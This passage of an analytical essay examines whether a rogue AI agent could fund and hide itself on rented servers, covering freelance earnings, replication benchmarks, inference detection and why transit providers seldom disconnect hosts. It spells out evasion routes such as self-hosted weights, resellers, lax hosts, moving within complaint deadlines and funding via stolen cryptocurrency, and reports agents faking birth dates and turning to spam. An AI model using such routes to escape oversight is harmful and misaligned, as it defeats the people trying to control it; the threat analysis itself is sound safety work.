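An agent that freelances doesn't have to buy stock, as it would to run a shop, and the platform supplies the clients. The main measure of how well agents could do the work is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects bought from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, 3D models, data analysis and web applications, and each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

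*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached 8.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Jobs that take people longer were not harder for the models. They finished some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music.

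The projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had an average price of $632.60 and a median of $200. The index excludes projects that required direct contact with the client, so it doesn't measure whether an agent could win the job, settle a misunderstanding or get paid. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues more broadly that even a high score would not imply that AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are so self-contained.

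An agent that fails five projects in six probably doesn't know which five to decline. If it did, it could still do reasonably well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human ones and tuned it on older models. For the two newer models it scored, the judge gave pass rates two to three times the human figure. The center also found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. One of GPT-5.5's attractive architectural renderings came from an image generator, and the 3D model that the client had asked for was so crude that a client who opened the file would want a refund.

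Models newer than Fable 5 also fall short of a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for staff.

### Getting hold of servers

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The resulting paper, *RepliBench* by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, reports that models could navigate a cloud company's website, choose a suitable server and handle cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated identity card. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten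 attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks.

Those results are now old. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent for a model from early 2023 to over 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing themselves on a server and keeping access to it. The institute cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

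The weaker skills have since improved. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a table on a benchmark-tracking site, lists tests from May 2026 in which models tried to copy themselves to a target machine. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a copy that responded 81 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Neither test involved paying for the machine over many months.

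Whether an agent can earn money depends on what it is willing to do as well as on its skill. In Andon Labs' trial of real businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Faisal adds that Astra asked for human help 21 times. A rogue agent that refused to give false details, as Fable did, would struggle to open accounts at any company that asks who it is. Hosts differ in how much they check, however, and an agent could look for one that checks little.

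### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea's remote IT workers are the closest human precedent for earning money quietly under false identities. They take jobs at foreign companies, often with stolen identities, and the government keeps most of their pay. According to a US government advisory of May 2022, there were thousands of these workers, and some earned more than $300,000 a year. The United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea estimated in 2024 that they brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year. Many of them do the job competently, so their employers have little reason to complain.

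American employers expect new hires to connect from American addresses, so the workers use "laptop farms". These are usually homes where a paid helper keeps the employers' laptops switched on so that the workers can log in from abroad. Christina Chapman ran one from her home in Arizona. According to US prosecutors, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, affected 309 American companies and generated more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from the home in 2023, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

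A month before that sentencing, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts and 21 websites. Employers have also caught such workers. The security training company KnowBe4 hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, and discovered the deception when the new laptop started loading malware.

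Investigators in these cases targeted laptops, bank accounts, websites and helpers. None of the cases involved disconnecting a network, and no network is publicly known to have lost its transit because of the workers. It is hard to see which network a transit provider would have cut off, since an employer who checked the logs would have found an ordinary home internet connection in Arizona.

An AI agent could copy much of this arrangement, including the helper, whom it could pay without meeting. But the helpers were a weakness, since investigators could search their homes and question them. And the North Koreans could do the work their employers wanted, which current models mostly can't.

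### A month's budget

If an agent rents eight graphics processors (GPUs) to run a large model, at $2 an hour each, its rent for a 720-hour month is 8 × $2 × 720, or $11,520. The cheaper cloud companies charged roughly that hourly rate in 2025 for an Nvidia H100, a common chip for this work. Another $480 for websites, accounts and transaction fees would bring the total to $12,000. A small model that fits on one GPU would cost $1,440 in rent, or about $1,500 with a few extras. If GPU prices changed, these totals would change nearly in proportion.

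If the agent lives by freelancing, the number of projects it must attempt each month is

$$n = \frac{C}{p \times v \times (1 - f)}$$

where $C$ is the monthly cost, $p$ is the chance that a client accepts the work, $v$ is the price of a project and $f$ is the platform's fee, taken here as 10 percent. The prices below come from the Remote Labor Index. The large model has Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent. The small one has the 2.5 percent of the best agent in October 2025, which is generous for a model of that size.

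| | Large model, average price | Large model, median price | Small model, average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $12,000 | $12,000 | $1,500 |
| Income per accepted project | $569 | $180 | $569 |
| Accepted projects needed | 22 | 67 | 3 |
| Projects attempted | 134 | 422 | 106 |

An agent running on a server with eight GPUs could probably work on several projects at once, so it might be able to complete 134 a month. Winning that many commissions would be harder. About 112 of the 134 clients would reject the work, and a platform would presumably close an account with that record within weeks. The agent would need a new identity each time this happened. Because the complaints would go to the platform, the platform would notice the agent but its host's upstream providers would not.

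The estimate could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. It assumes that the agent finds clients at no cost and that easy projects pay as well as hard ones. It also assumes that the agent has the abilities of Fable 5, whose weights are not public, and runs on a server whose size is a guess. But an agent could do better than estimated by specialising. The early successes on the index were concentrated in a few kinds of work, including sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval, and an agent that took only such jobs would disappoint fewer clients.

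Running a shop looks no better for now. If Fable's five businesses had continued at the pace of their first 77 hours, they would have brought in about $6,500 a month and spent about $16,000, not counting server rent. New businesses often lose money on advertising at first, so their first three days may not be typical.

### When honest work does not pay

A rogue agent that can't earn enough to pay its host loses its server, as any other customer in arrears would, even without a transit cutoff. If quiet work doesn't cover the rent, the agent might turn to fraud first, which someone would notice, making a cutoff more likely. Bottleneck Labs' experiment gives this some support, since two of its seven agents moved quickly to spam or false billing when nothing else was working, though the fraud made no money either.

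The agents that stay online for long will therefore be unusual. Some may have found honest-looking work that they do well, and others may have started with money. A theft of $100,000 in cryptocurrency would pay for the large server in the example for eight months. The victim would complain, but the evidence would concern the theft and the receiving wallets. The agent would not need to do anything else in that time that a stranger could report.

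Rising capability would help an agent earn more and draw fewer complaints. If clients accepted half of its projects at the average price, the agent with the $12,000 budget would need to attempt 43 projects a month instead of 134, and would leave about 21 clients dissatisfied instead of 112. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year. An agent might not have to steal a leading model to benefit from such progress. Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models, several of which have downloadable weights, are only about 111 days behind Western ones on Vending-Bench 2.

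## What running a model on a rented server reveals, and to whom

An agent that rents a server must either run a model on it or call a model that runs elsewhere. Both leave traces that spam traps and honeypots don't record. These traces may be visible to the host, its transit provider, anyone who scans the internet and, in some arrangements, the company that runs the model.

### The hosting company

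A large model needs suitable hardware, and the host knows what the tenant ordered, such as a server with eight GPUs. The host also has the name and email address given at sign-up, the payment records, the IP addresses the customer uses to log in to the control panel, and the volume of traffic the server sends. It usually knows roughly how much power the machine draws. But the hardware alone doesn't show that a tenant is running a model, because customers rent the same machines to render films, simulate proteins and train models.

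Measurements of the GPUs can narrow this down. NVIDIA's chips have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads. Their classifier recognised 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. However, it only detects whether a GPU is training a model, so it would put a quiet AI tenant in the same "not training" category as someone running a chatbot or rendering a film.

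In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. All the data came from one chip in a test facility, with each workload running in a continuous loop, so a server running several customers' jobs might be harder to read.

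A host has the physical access this method requires, but its ordinary meters are far too slow. The probe took 10 million readings a second. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, but that is still about 39,000 a second. A billing meter that reports once a minute would miss the pattern. The built-in counters are easier to collect data from, but software has to read them, and the customer normally controls the software on a dedicated server.

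Data centre operators already know that training and inference draw power differently at the scale of a whole building. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare, because all the chips peak together, while inference left about 21 percent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognise a large training run from an external power meter, using synthetic data, and treats inference as the harmless case that the detector must not mistake for training. Most of this research serves proposals to limit or monitor the training of powerful models while leaving inference alone, so the detectors are designed to ignore the kind of work a quiet tenant does.

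The host of a virtual machine is also technically able to read its disk. If the disk is not encrypted, a file of model weights is easy to recognise. The host would learn little from finding one, since developers publish many models for anyone to download and run.

### How much traffic a model sends

A transit provider sees packets going to and from the host's addresses, but not the hardware, payment or power records. The packets are mostly encrypted, and the provider usually keeps only summaries or samples of them, like the records a carrier and an exchange point supplied for the CyberBunker study. Those summaries show which addresses exchanged data, on which ports, and how much.

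The volume is small. A token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, is about four bytes of English text. The traffic from a server that sends out everything its model writes is

$$\text{bits per second} = \text{tokens per second} \times \text{bytes per token} \times 8$$

At 10,000 tokens a second, this comes to 0.32 Mbit/s. Current servers are faster. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists benchmark results for a server with eight B200 chips, which produces about 90,000 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, and about 56,000 with the larger DeepSeek R1. Both figures are for a server that must also answer each user promptly.

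Protocol overhead can add far more data than the text of a reply. Many services stream replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, wrapped in labels and formatting. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports 398 to 440 bytes per output token for streamed replies in one set of tests, about a hundred times the size of the text. The last row of the table uses 440 bytes.

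| Case | Tokens per second | Bytes per token | Traffic | Share of a 10 Gbit/s port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 10,000 | 4 | 0.32 Mbit/s | 0.003% |
| DeepSeek R1, plain text | 56,121 | 4 | 1.8 Mbit/s | 0.02% |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain text | 90,205 | 4 | 2.9 Mbit/s | 0.03% |
| gpt-oss-120b, streamed | 90,205 | 440 | 318 Mbit/s | 3.2% |

Encryption and packet headers add somewhat more traffic. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* lists a faster benchmark, in which a single B200 handles 44,489 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b, apparently counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. Even if eight B200s sent out all those tokens as plain text, they would fill about 0.1 percent of the port.

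The table describes a server that runs at full capacity and sells its model's output to the public. An agent that runs a model for its own use sends far less, because most of what the model writes is planning, drafts and instructions to other programs on the same machine. In Bouazizi's tests of self-hosted models, requests and replies passed over the loopback interface, which connects a computer to itself. A transit provider sees only what the agent does on the internet, such as loading a web page or delivering a finished translation.

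Downloading the weights takes more bandwidth, but only happens once. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model's size as 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB, which would take about nine minutes to download at 1 Gbit/s. The model fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. In a carrier's records, the download looks like someone restoring a backup or copying a video archive. The sending address could be a clue if it belonged to a well-known library of models, but many developers download from those libraries every day.

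Training spread over many machines requires far more bandwidth than inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a group of 128 GPUs needs to receive about 85 kilobytes a second for inference, compared with 131 gigabytes a second in each direction to share the updates of a training run. It presents this gap, a factor of about 1.5 million, as a way to permit inference while preventing large-scale training. Measuring traffic volume would therefore be a good way to detect distributed training but a very poor way to detect a tenant quietly running inference.

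### Recognising a model from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a message's content but leaves its size and timing visible. When a service streams a reply, the sequence of packet sizes follows the lengths of the words, and the gaps between packets depend partly on how fast the model generates text. Several research groups have shown that an observer can learn a surprising amount from these patterns.

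In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether someone watching the connection could tell what a user had asked. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted replies. They projected that with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, the classifier could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms.

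That projection depends on a fairly small sample. For three OpenAI models, the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the classifier must find half of the targets. One false alarm among about 2,300 background conversations would produce exactly this drop. So "100 percent" probably means no errors in a sample of about that size, which is too small to show how often the classifier would err over 10,000 conversations, let alone millions. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. Some providers have changed how they stream replies since the researchers told them of the problem.

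Identifying the model is easier than identifying the topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten downloadable models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7 percent of the time from the sizes, directions and timing of the packets. Accuracy was still 92 percent with 20 models to choose from. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, and could often identify the kind of task from a single agent's traffic.

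This is close to an agent selling access to a model from a rented server, but the test conditions made identification easier. Every trace came from a language model, the classifier had trained on all the candidates, and the researchers knew where each exchange began and ended. They also captured every packet at the edge of the server. A carrier that samples one packet in 1,000 would record, on average, half a packet from a 500-packet reply, which is too little to show the pattern. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unapproved agents on company computers, lists similar limitations. The approach needs a capture point on the path and a trained model for each agent and provider, and its result is only probabilistic and does not identify the user. *ANT* (2026) supplies 276,417 recorded traffic flows for training such classifiers, but it too records them on the user's side, where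 an employer might monitor its own staff.

Fingerprints might expose a rogue agent if it sold access to a stolen model, because the developer could become a customer and compare the traffic with its own. But Pouryousef and colleagues found that the fingerprint comes from the whole serving system, including the software and the model's later training, so a stolen copy on different equipment might not match. The developer would probably learn more by reading the model's replies.

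None of these methods works against an agent that runs a model only for its own use, because the token stream they analyse never leaves the machine.

### What a scan would find

An outside scanner such as Censys gets even less information than a transit provider. It detects only the ports that accept connections from strangers, and the replies from those ports. The standard programs for serving models give recognisable replies, so a scanner can find a model that its operator has left open to the internet, but not one that accepts connections only from its own machine. A reply doesn't identify the customer who rents the server or show whether anyone authorised the model to be there. Developers often leave test servers open, so an exposed model isn't necessarily unauthorised.

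### Own weights or someone else's model

Everything so far applies to agents that have their own copy of the weights. Many agents don't need one. They run a small program on a cheap server and send each question to a commercial model over the internet, paying by the token. The hosting company then sees no GPU order or unusual power use, but the company providing the model knows much more about what the agent is doing.

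A commercial provider has to decrypt the agent's requests to answer them, so it can read the full text in both directions. It can also see the account, the payment method and the address the requests come from. In Bouazizi's measurements, a personal assistant agent sent about 176 kilobytes and received about 354 per task. The uploads were that large because requests to the model included the accumulated context, the standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. A provider that receives such requests from a rogue agent can follow what the agent is trying to do, how it earns money and which services it uses.

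The model provider can also stop the agent by closing its account. This is more precise than a transit cutoff because it takes effect at the next request, affects nobody else, and needs no cooperation from the host or its upstreams. The provider may not notice the agent in time, since it may have millions of customers and an agent that sells translations sends requests much like those of a lawful translation business. But the provider can at least search the text for signs that no human is in charge.

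| | Commercial model | Downloadable model run by another company | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompts | The model's developer or a cloud company that resells it | The company running the model | Nobody outside the server |
| Who can stop the model | The same company | The same company | The host, by switching off the server |
| What the agent's host sees | A small server contacting a known AI service | A small server contacting a known AI service | A GPU server with little traffic |

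A transit provider can see that a server contacts a known AI service, but not the content of its requests. An agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day, at half a megabyte each, would average about 0.05 Mbit/s. Apps, customer service systems and programming tools contact the same services in the same way.

A developer cannot observe an agent that runs on its own copy of a model. If OpenAI or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it receives no report when somebody runs them. If an agent steals a model, the developer may discover the theft from its own records, but the stolen copy sends it no information about where it is running. Cutting off the host's transit would therefore be unnecessary for agents that the model provider can easily stop, but for agents running their own copies, the provider has no live evidence to give the host or anyone else.

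### Why recognising inference would not be enough

If every host used a perfect inference detector, it would flag every customer who runs a model, and nearly all of those customers would be lawful.

If every quiet AI tenant runs a model, then among the servers that run one, the share belonging to rogue agents is

$$P(\text{rogue} \mid \text{inference}) = \frac{P(\text{rogue})}{P(\text{inference})}$$

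So the detector can improve the odds by a factor of at most $1/P(\text{inference})$. If 60 percent of rented GPU servers run inference, that factor is 1.67. It is much larger among servers of all kinds, because a smaller share of them run inference. The table shows both cases with invented numbers. The "imperfect detector" has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari reported for recognising training, assuming an inference detector would do about as well.

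| | GPU servers | Servers of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Servers examined | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Servers running inference | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogue agents among them | 5 | 5 |
| Rogue share of servers flagged by a perfect detector | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Servers flagged by an imperfect detector | about 60,560 | about 4,020 |
| Rogue share of those | 1 in 12,200 | 1 in 810 |

In the GPU column, the detector's errors barely matter because nearly all the suspects are customers running lawful inference. Even with a better probe or classifier, only 1 in 12,000 flagged customers would be rogue. For half of them to be rogue, an investigator would need a detector that separates rogue inference from lawful inference and wrongly flags only about one lawful customer in 12,000. No published method attempts this, and it isn't obvious what physical difference it could measure, since a GPU draws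 the same power whether a person's company or an agent's company ordered the translation it is producing.

The host's sign-up and payment records could help more. If 80 percent of rogue agents, but only 2 percent of lawful customers running models, paid in cryptocurrency and gave contact details that nobody could verify, looking only at customers who did both would leave 4 rogue agents among about 1,204 GPU tenants, or 1 in 300. Among servers of all kinds, it would leave 4 in about 24. These percentages are guesses, and nobody has the data to replace them. They do suggest that these records are more useful than the host's power meter, and that a transit provider, which has neither, is badly placed to look for quiet tenants.

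If one in six customers on a list were rogue, the host would have reason to look at them more closely, but that would hardly be enough to justify disconnecting a network.

### Identity checks when renting a server

Banks must identify customers before opening accounts for them, and several governments have considered requiring hosting companies to do the same. As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general rule requiring this for server rentals.

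The most direct American attempt came in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that US providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and similar resources) run customer identification programmes. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would also have let the department restrict access by certain foreign persons or countries, and required reports when foreign customers trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The identity checks were for foreign customers, according to another law firm, Baker Botts, and would have extended to foreign resellers of American services. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

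Later measures have mostly concerned China's access to advanced chips. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). In November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to stop customers from remotely renting AI hardware that export controls forbid them to buy (Haslam, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, 2026; Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The news aggregator V³ Aware, in *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*, describes the rule as an identification requirement for data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

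A broader duty was still a request in December. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, renewed a call for the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires domain name registries and registrars to verify who registers a name, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to check the traders who sell through them. Both laws also apply to hosting companies, but neither generally requires them to verify who rents a server. Hosts can still ask for documents, and many do when an order looks like fraud.

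CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and partner agencies from five countries recommend that internet service providers vet new customers as a defence against bulletproof hosts. They suggest collecting proof of identity and company details, and confirming a bank account with a one-cent payment. They also suggest having the customer send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can receive messages but not send them.

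A strict identity check would stop an agent with no identity to offer. The models in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests could choose a server and pay for it, but they all failed when sign-up required a selfie and a matching identity card. Newer models may do better. North Korea's remote workers passed employers' checks with stolen identities and paid helpers, so even careful vetting would miss some agents. Vetting would still give investigators a name, a document or a bank account to trace, which they don't get when a customer provides only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet.

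The American measures would mostly miss a quiet tenant even if all of them were in force. The reporting duty in the 2024 proposal would not apply because the tenant trains no large model. The November rule concerns companies from a few countries, and a rogue agent need not claim any connection with them. Resale weakens identity checks further. CISA and its partners warn that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers from legitimate providers, as MaxiDed's merchants did, and that these providers may not know about it. A check by the original provider would then identify the reseller but not the tenant.

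## What transit providers require before they disconnect a customer

An investigator who found a quiet AI tenant and identified its host would still need someone to disconnect the tenant. If the host refused, the investigator could take the evidence to the host's upstream providers, as the Washington Post did with McColo. But the host pays those providers, and whether they cut it off depends largely on what they expect to lose by dropping it or by keeping it.

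### The upstream's calculation

A transit provider that keeps a troublesome host takes several risks. A court or regulator might penalise it, journalists might embarrass it, and a blocklist operator might list the provider's own addresses, which would anger its other customers. If it disconnects the host, it loses the host's fees and may face a claim for wrongful termination. As an illustration, the provider disconnects when

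$$p_L L + p_R R + p_B B > M + p_W W$$

where $L$, $R$ and $B$ are the legal, reputational and blocklisting costs of keeping the host, $M$ is the profit the provider would lose without it, and $W$ is the cost of a successful claim. Each $p$ is the chance of that cost. Providers presumably don't write this down, and the figures below, in euros, are invented.

| | Host with spammers and malware | Host with one quiet AI tenant |
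|---|---|---|
| Legal cost | 5% × 1,000,000 = 50,000 | 0 |
| Reputational cost | 30% × 200,000 = 60,000 | 0 |
| Blocklisting cost | 20% × 500,000 = 100,000 | 0 |
| **Total cost of keeping the host** | **210,000** | **0** |
| Lost profit | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Wrongful termination claim | 10% × 300,000 = 30,000 | 40% × 300,000 = 120,000 |
| **Total cost of disconnecting it** | **174,000** | **264,000** |

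The first three terms fall to zero for the quiet tenant because nobody outside has complained. A court has no ignored warning to consider, a journalist has no story, and a blocklist operator has nothing to list. The claim becomes riskier because the provider can't show that the host broke its contract. The provider loses nothing by keeping the host, so it would do so even if the fees were tiny.

Publicity can quickly lead transit providers to disconnect a customer, as it did with McColo's upstreams. CORRECTIV (2024), a German investigative newsroom, reported that European IT companies gradually stopped serving Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation campaign that clones news sites, after CORRECTIV and a research group exposed the companies' role. But if a tenant causes no visible abuse, somebody would first have to find something to report.

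A transit provider that receives a credible complaint about one tenant will probably try dropping traffic to a single address before disconnecting the whole host, because it would keep almost all of the host's fees and be less likely to provoke a lawsuit.

### The evidence aurologic asks for

The German company aurologic, which sells transit and data centre services from Langen, near Frankfurt, has published unusually clear rules for complaints. According to its *Imprint*, a complaint should include the IP address, an exact description of the abuse, proof, and the exact time and time zone. The company ignores complaints that don't name an address on its network and automatically forwards the rest to the customer. It answers requests for information about customers only when a German authority sends them in proper legal form.

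Aurologic's terms of service then allow it to drop all traffic to the address if the customer hasn't resolved the problem within 24 hours, according to *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, published by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future in November 2025. Aurologic reserves the right to act without waiting for this process only in "rare cases posing higher risks".

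These requirements suit spam fairly well. The headers of a spam message show the sending address and the time, which matters because a rented address can pass from one customer to another. Someone complaining about a quiet AI tenant might have the address but would struggle to supply the rest. aurologic defines abuse as use that falls outside German and European law or breaks its terms of service, so the complainant would have to name the law or term that the agent was breaking. If the agent had harmed nobody, there would also be no incident for which to give a time.

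Forwarding the complaint also alerts the host that someone has found the tenant, and the agent will learn this too if the host passes the message on. A spammer who learns of a complaint can also move, but an agent that can copy its weights to a new server might do so within the 24 hours.

### The networks aurologic kept

Recorded Future identified more than a dozen networks that it suspects of enabling cybercrime and that used aurologic for transit. The table lists four of them, as they stood between late August and early November 2025.

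| Network | Address blocks routed through aurologic | What Recorded Future observed on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Global-Data System IT Corporation | All 11 | One of the ten highest densities of malicious activity it measured |
| Femo IT Solutions | Both | Control servers for several malware families |
| Railnet | About 95% of 19 | More than 30 malware families |
| Aeza International | About half | Malware that steals passwords or controls computers remotely |

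The first two networks had no other upstream provider, so aurologic had about as much power over them as a transit provider can have. The evidence against them was also the kind that had led to earlier cutoffs.

A provider may know little about its customers, as another of aurologic's shows. In April 2025 somebody registered a network in the name of metaspinner net, a software company in Hamburg, and began announcing it exclusively through aurologic. The real company had nothing to do with the network and later gave Recorded Future a falsified agreement that had been used in the registration. Recorded Future thinks a basic check against public company records would have exposed the fraud. In October, when the network had more than 76 malware control servers, its operators moved all 12 of its address blocks to Railnet, which also reached the internet mainly through aurologic.

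Other upstreams have required less before disconnecting a customer. DataCamp, a British company, ended its contract with Aeza, a Russian host, after researchers described Aeza's part in the Doppelganger campaign. Aeza then turned to aurologic. A host needs only one willing upstream, so whether it stays online depends largely on the provider that requires the most before disconnecting it.

### Hofmann's defence

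For *Inside Doppelganger*, a CORRECTIV investigation, Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024) visited Joseph Hofmann, aurologic's chief executive, in June 2024 and showed him a link to a fake *Der Spiegel* article. Hofmann traced the connection on his own computer and was surprised to find that it ran through his network, but he did not accept this as proof against a customer. "The authorities have to contact us," he said. He added that he wasn't allowed to scan his networks for such content or look into his customers' storage, and that if he threw everyone out he would eventually have no sales, a concern represented by $M$ in the inequality.

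Recorded Future summarises Hofmann as saying in the interview that only formal contact from authorities would prompt action. That is a little harsher than his account, since he also told the reporters that aurologic responded to abuse reports that contained sufficient evidence. Spamhaus told the reporters that aurologic had not answered dozens of reports about one customer. After publication, Hofmann replied that aurologic had contacted Spamhaus many times and that Spamhaus had not withdrawn the reports. He has since denied that aurologic has a considerable history of supporting bulletproof hosts, and has described neutrality as "the art of being impartial".

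Parts of this defence are strong. aurologic runs a network with more than 250,000 addresses and thousands of connections to customers, many of whom have customers of their own. Hofmann told CORRECTIV that he knew only a few of the dozen or so companies the reporters asked about. Recorded Future also concedes that aurologic may not be breaking German law, even by carrying Aeza International after the United States and Britain sanctioned that company. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) reports that Europe had taken no action against Aeza by December 2025.

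Other parts of Hofmann's argument are weaker. When the United States imposed sanctions in July 2025, he pointed out that Aeza Group, the Russian parent, was not aurologic's customer. The routing data support this, but they also show aurologic carrying Aeza International, which the same sanctions named. Waiting for the authorities also works only if they contact the provider. Hofmann was still waiting to hear from the German government, although Bernhard and colleagues found that an early version of the research on Doppelganger had been circulating in its foreign and interior ministries since the spring.

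In a review published in March, Recorded Future (2026) again described high-risk networks that had often used aurologic for transit during 2025. Two years of criticism had evidently not hurt the company enough to make it change its decision. One likely reason is that aurologic sells to other businesses, and some of its customers may value an upstream provider that resists pressure. A provider that keeps networks with dozens of malware control servers is unlikely to disconnect one because a tenant is running a language model.

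### How each company passes the complaint on

Hofmann's point about customers of customers applies to most of the industry. Arnold describes a typical conversation after an investigator finds a bad server. The data centre's operator refers the investigator to the customer who keeps equipment there. That customer only looks after the hardware and sends the investigator to the server's owner. The owner rents out virtual machines and has not checked who the tenants are. The upstream provider replies that it just routes packets and that policing their content would look like censorship.

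All of these answers may be true. In bulletproof hosting, though, the same people sometimes run several of the companies and use the separation to delay investigators. Spamhaus knows of cases in which a company that received a police request told the bulletproof host's operators about it. The separation can also support a legal threat. One bulletproof host, now defunct, bought connectivity from legitimate data centres through its own shell companies, which posed as internet providers. When a data centre was about to suspend service, the host threatened legal action, arguing that an internet provider isn't liable for what its customers do. The risk of a wrongful termination claim is therefore a real concern for suppliers, and an abusive customer can deliberately increase it.

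An AI tenant that causes no visible abuse would get much of this protection just by renting from a reseller. Someone who wants the upstream provider to act needs evidence that perhaps only the reseller has, such as payment records, and the reseller would lose a good customer by handing it over.

### When a provider becomes liable

The legal term in the inequality depends on what a provider knows, and in some cases even knowledge does not make it liable. The EU's Digital Services Act treats hosting and transmission differently. Under Article 6, a hosting company is not liable for illegal content or activity on its servers if it has no actual knowledge of it, or if it acts quickly once it does. Hetzner, a large German hosting company, cites this article as the basis for its complaint procedure. It gives the customer a deadline to respond and sends a reminder. If the customer doesn't answer,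 an employee checks the content before the company locks the address.

Article 4 covers companies that merely transmit data, as a transit provider does. They are not liable as long as they don't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. Actual knowledge does not by itself remove this protection, although a court or authority can still order them to stop an infringement. Recorded Future writes that transit providers have no general duty to police customers unless they have actual knowledge of illegal use. The Act is, if anything, more lenient than that for the part of aurologic's business that only carries traffic. The stricter rule applies to the servers the company also rents out.

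A complaint about an AI tenant might not give even a host actual knowledge of illegality. Under Article 16, a notice gives a host that knowledge if a diligent host could recognise from it that something is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a phishing page easily meets that test, but a complaint that nobody supervises the software on a server probably doesn't, because a lawyer would first have to work out which law the lack of supervision breaks.

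American law has moved in the same direction, at least for copyright. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its subscribers' music piracy. The Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable because it neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that holding Cox liable merely for failing to cut off infringing accounts would go beyond the Court's precedents (quoted in Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026).

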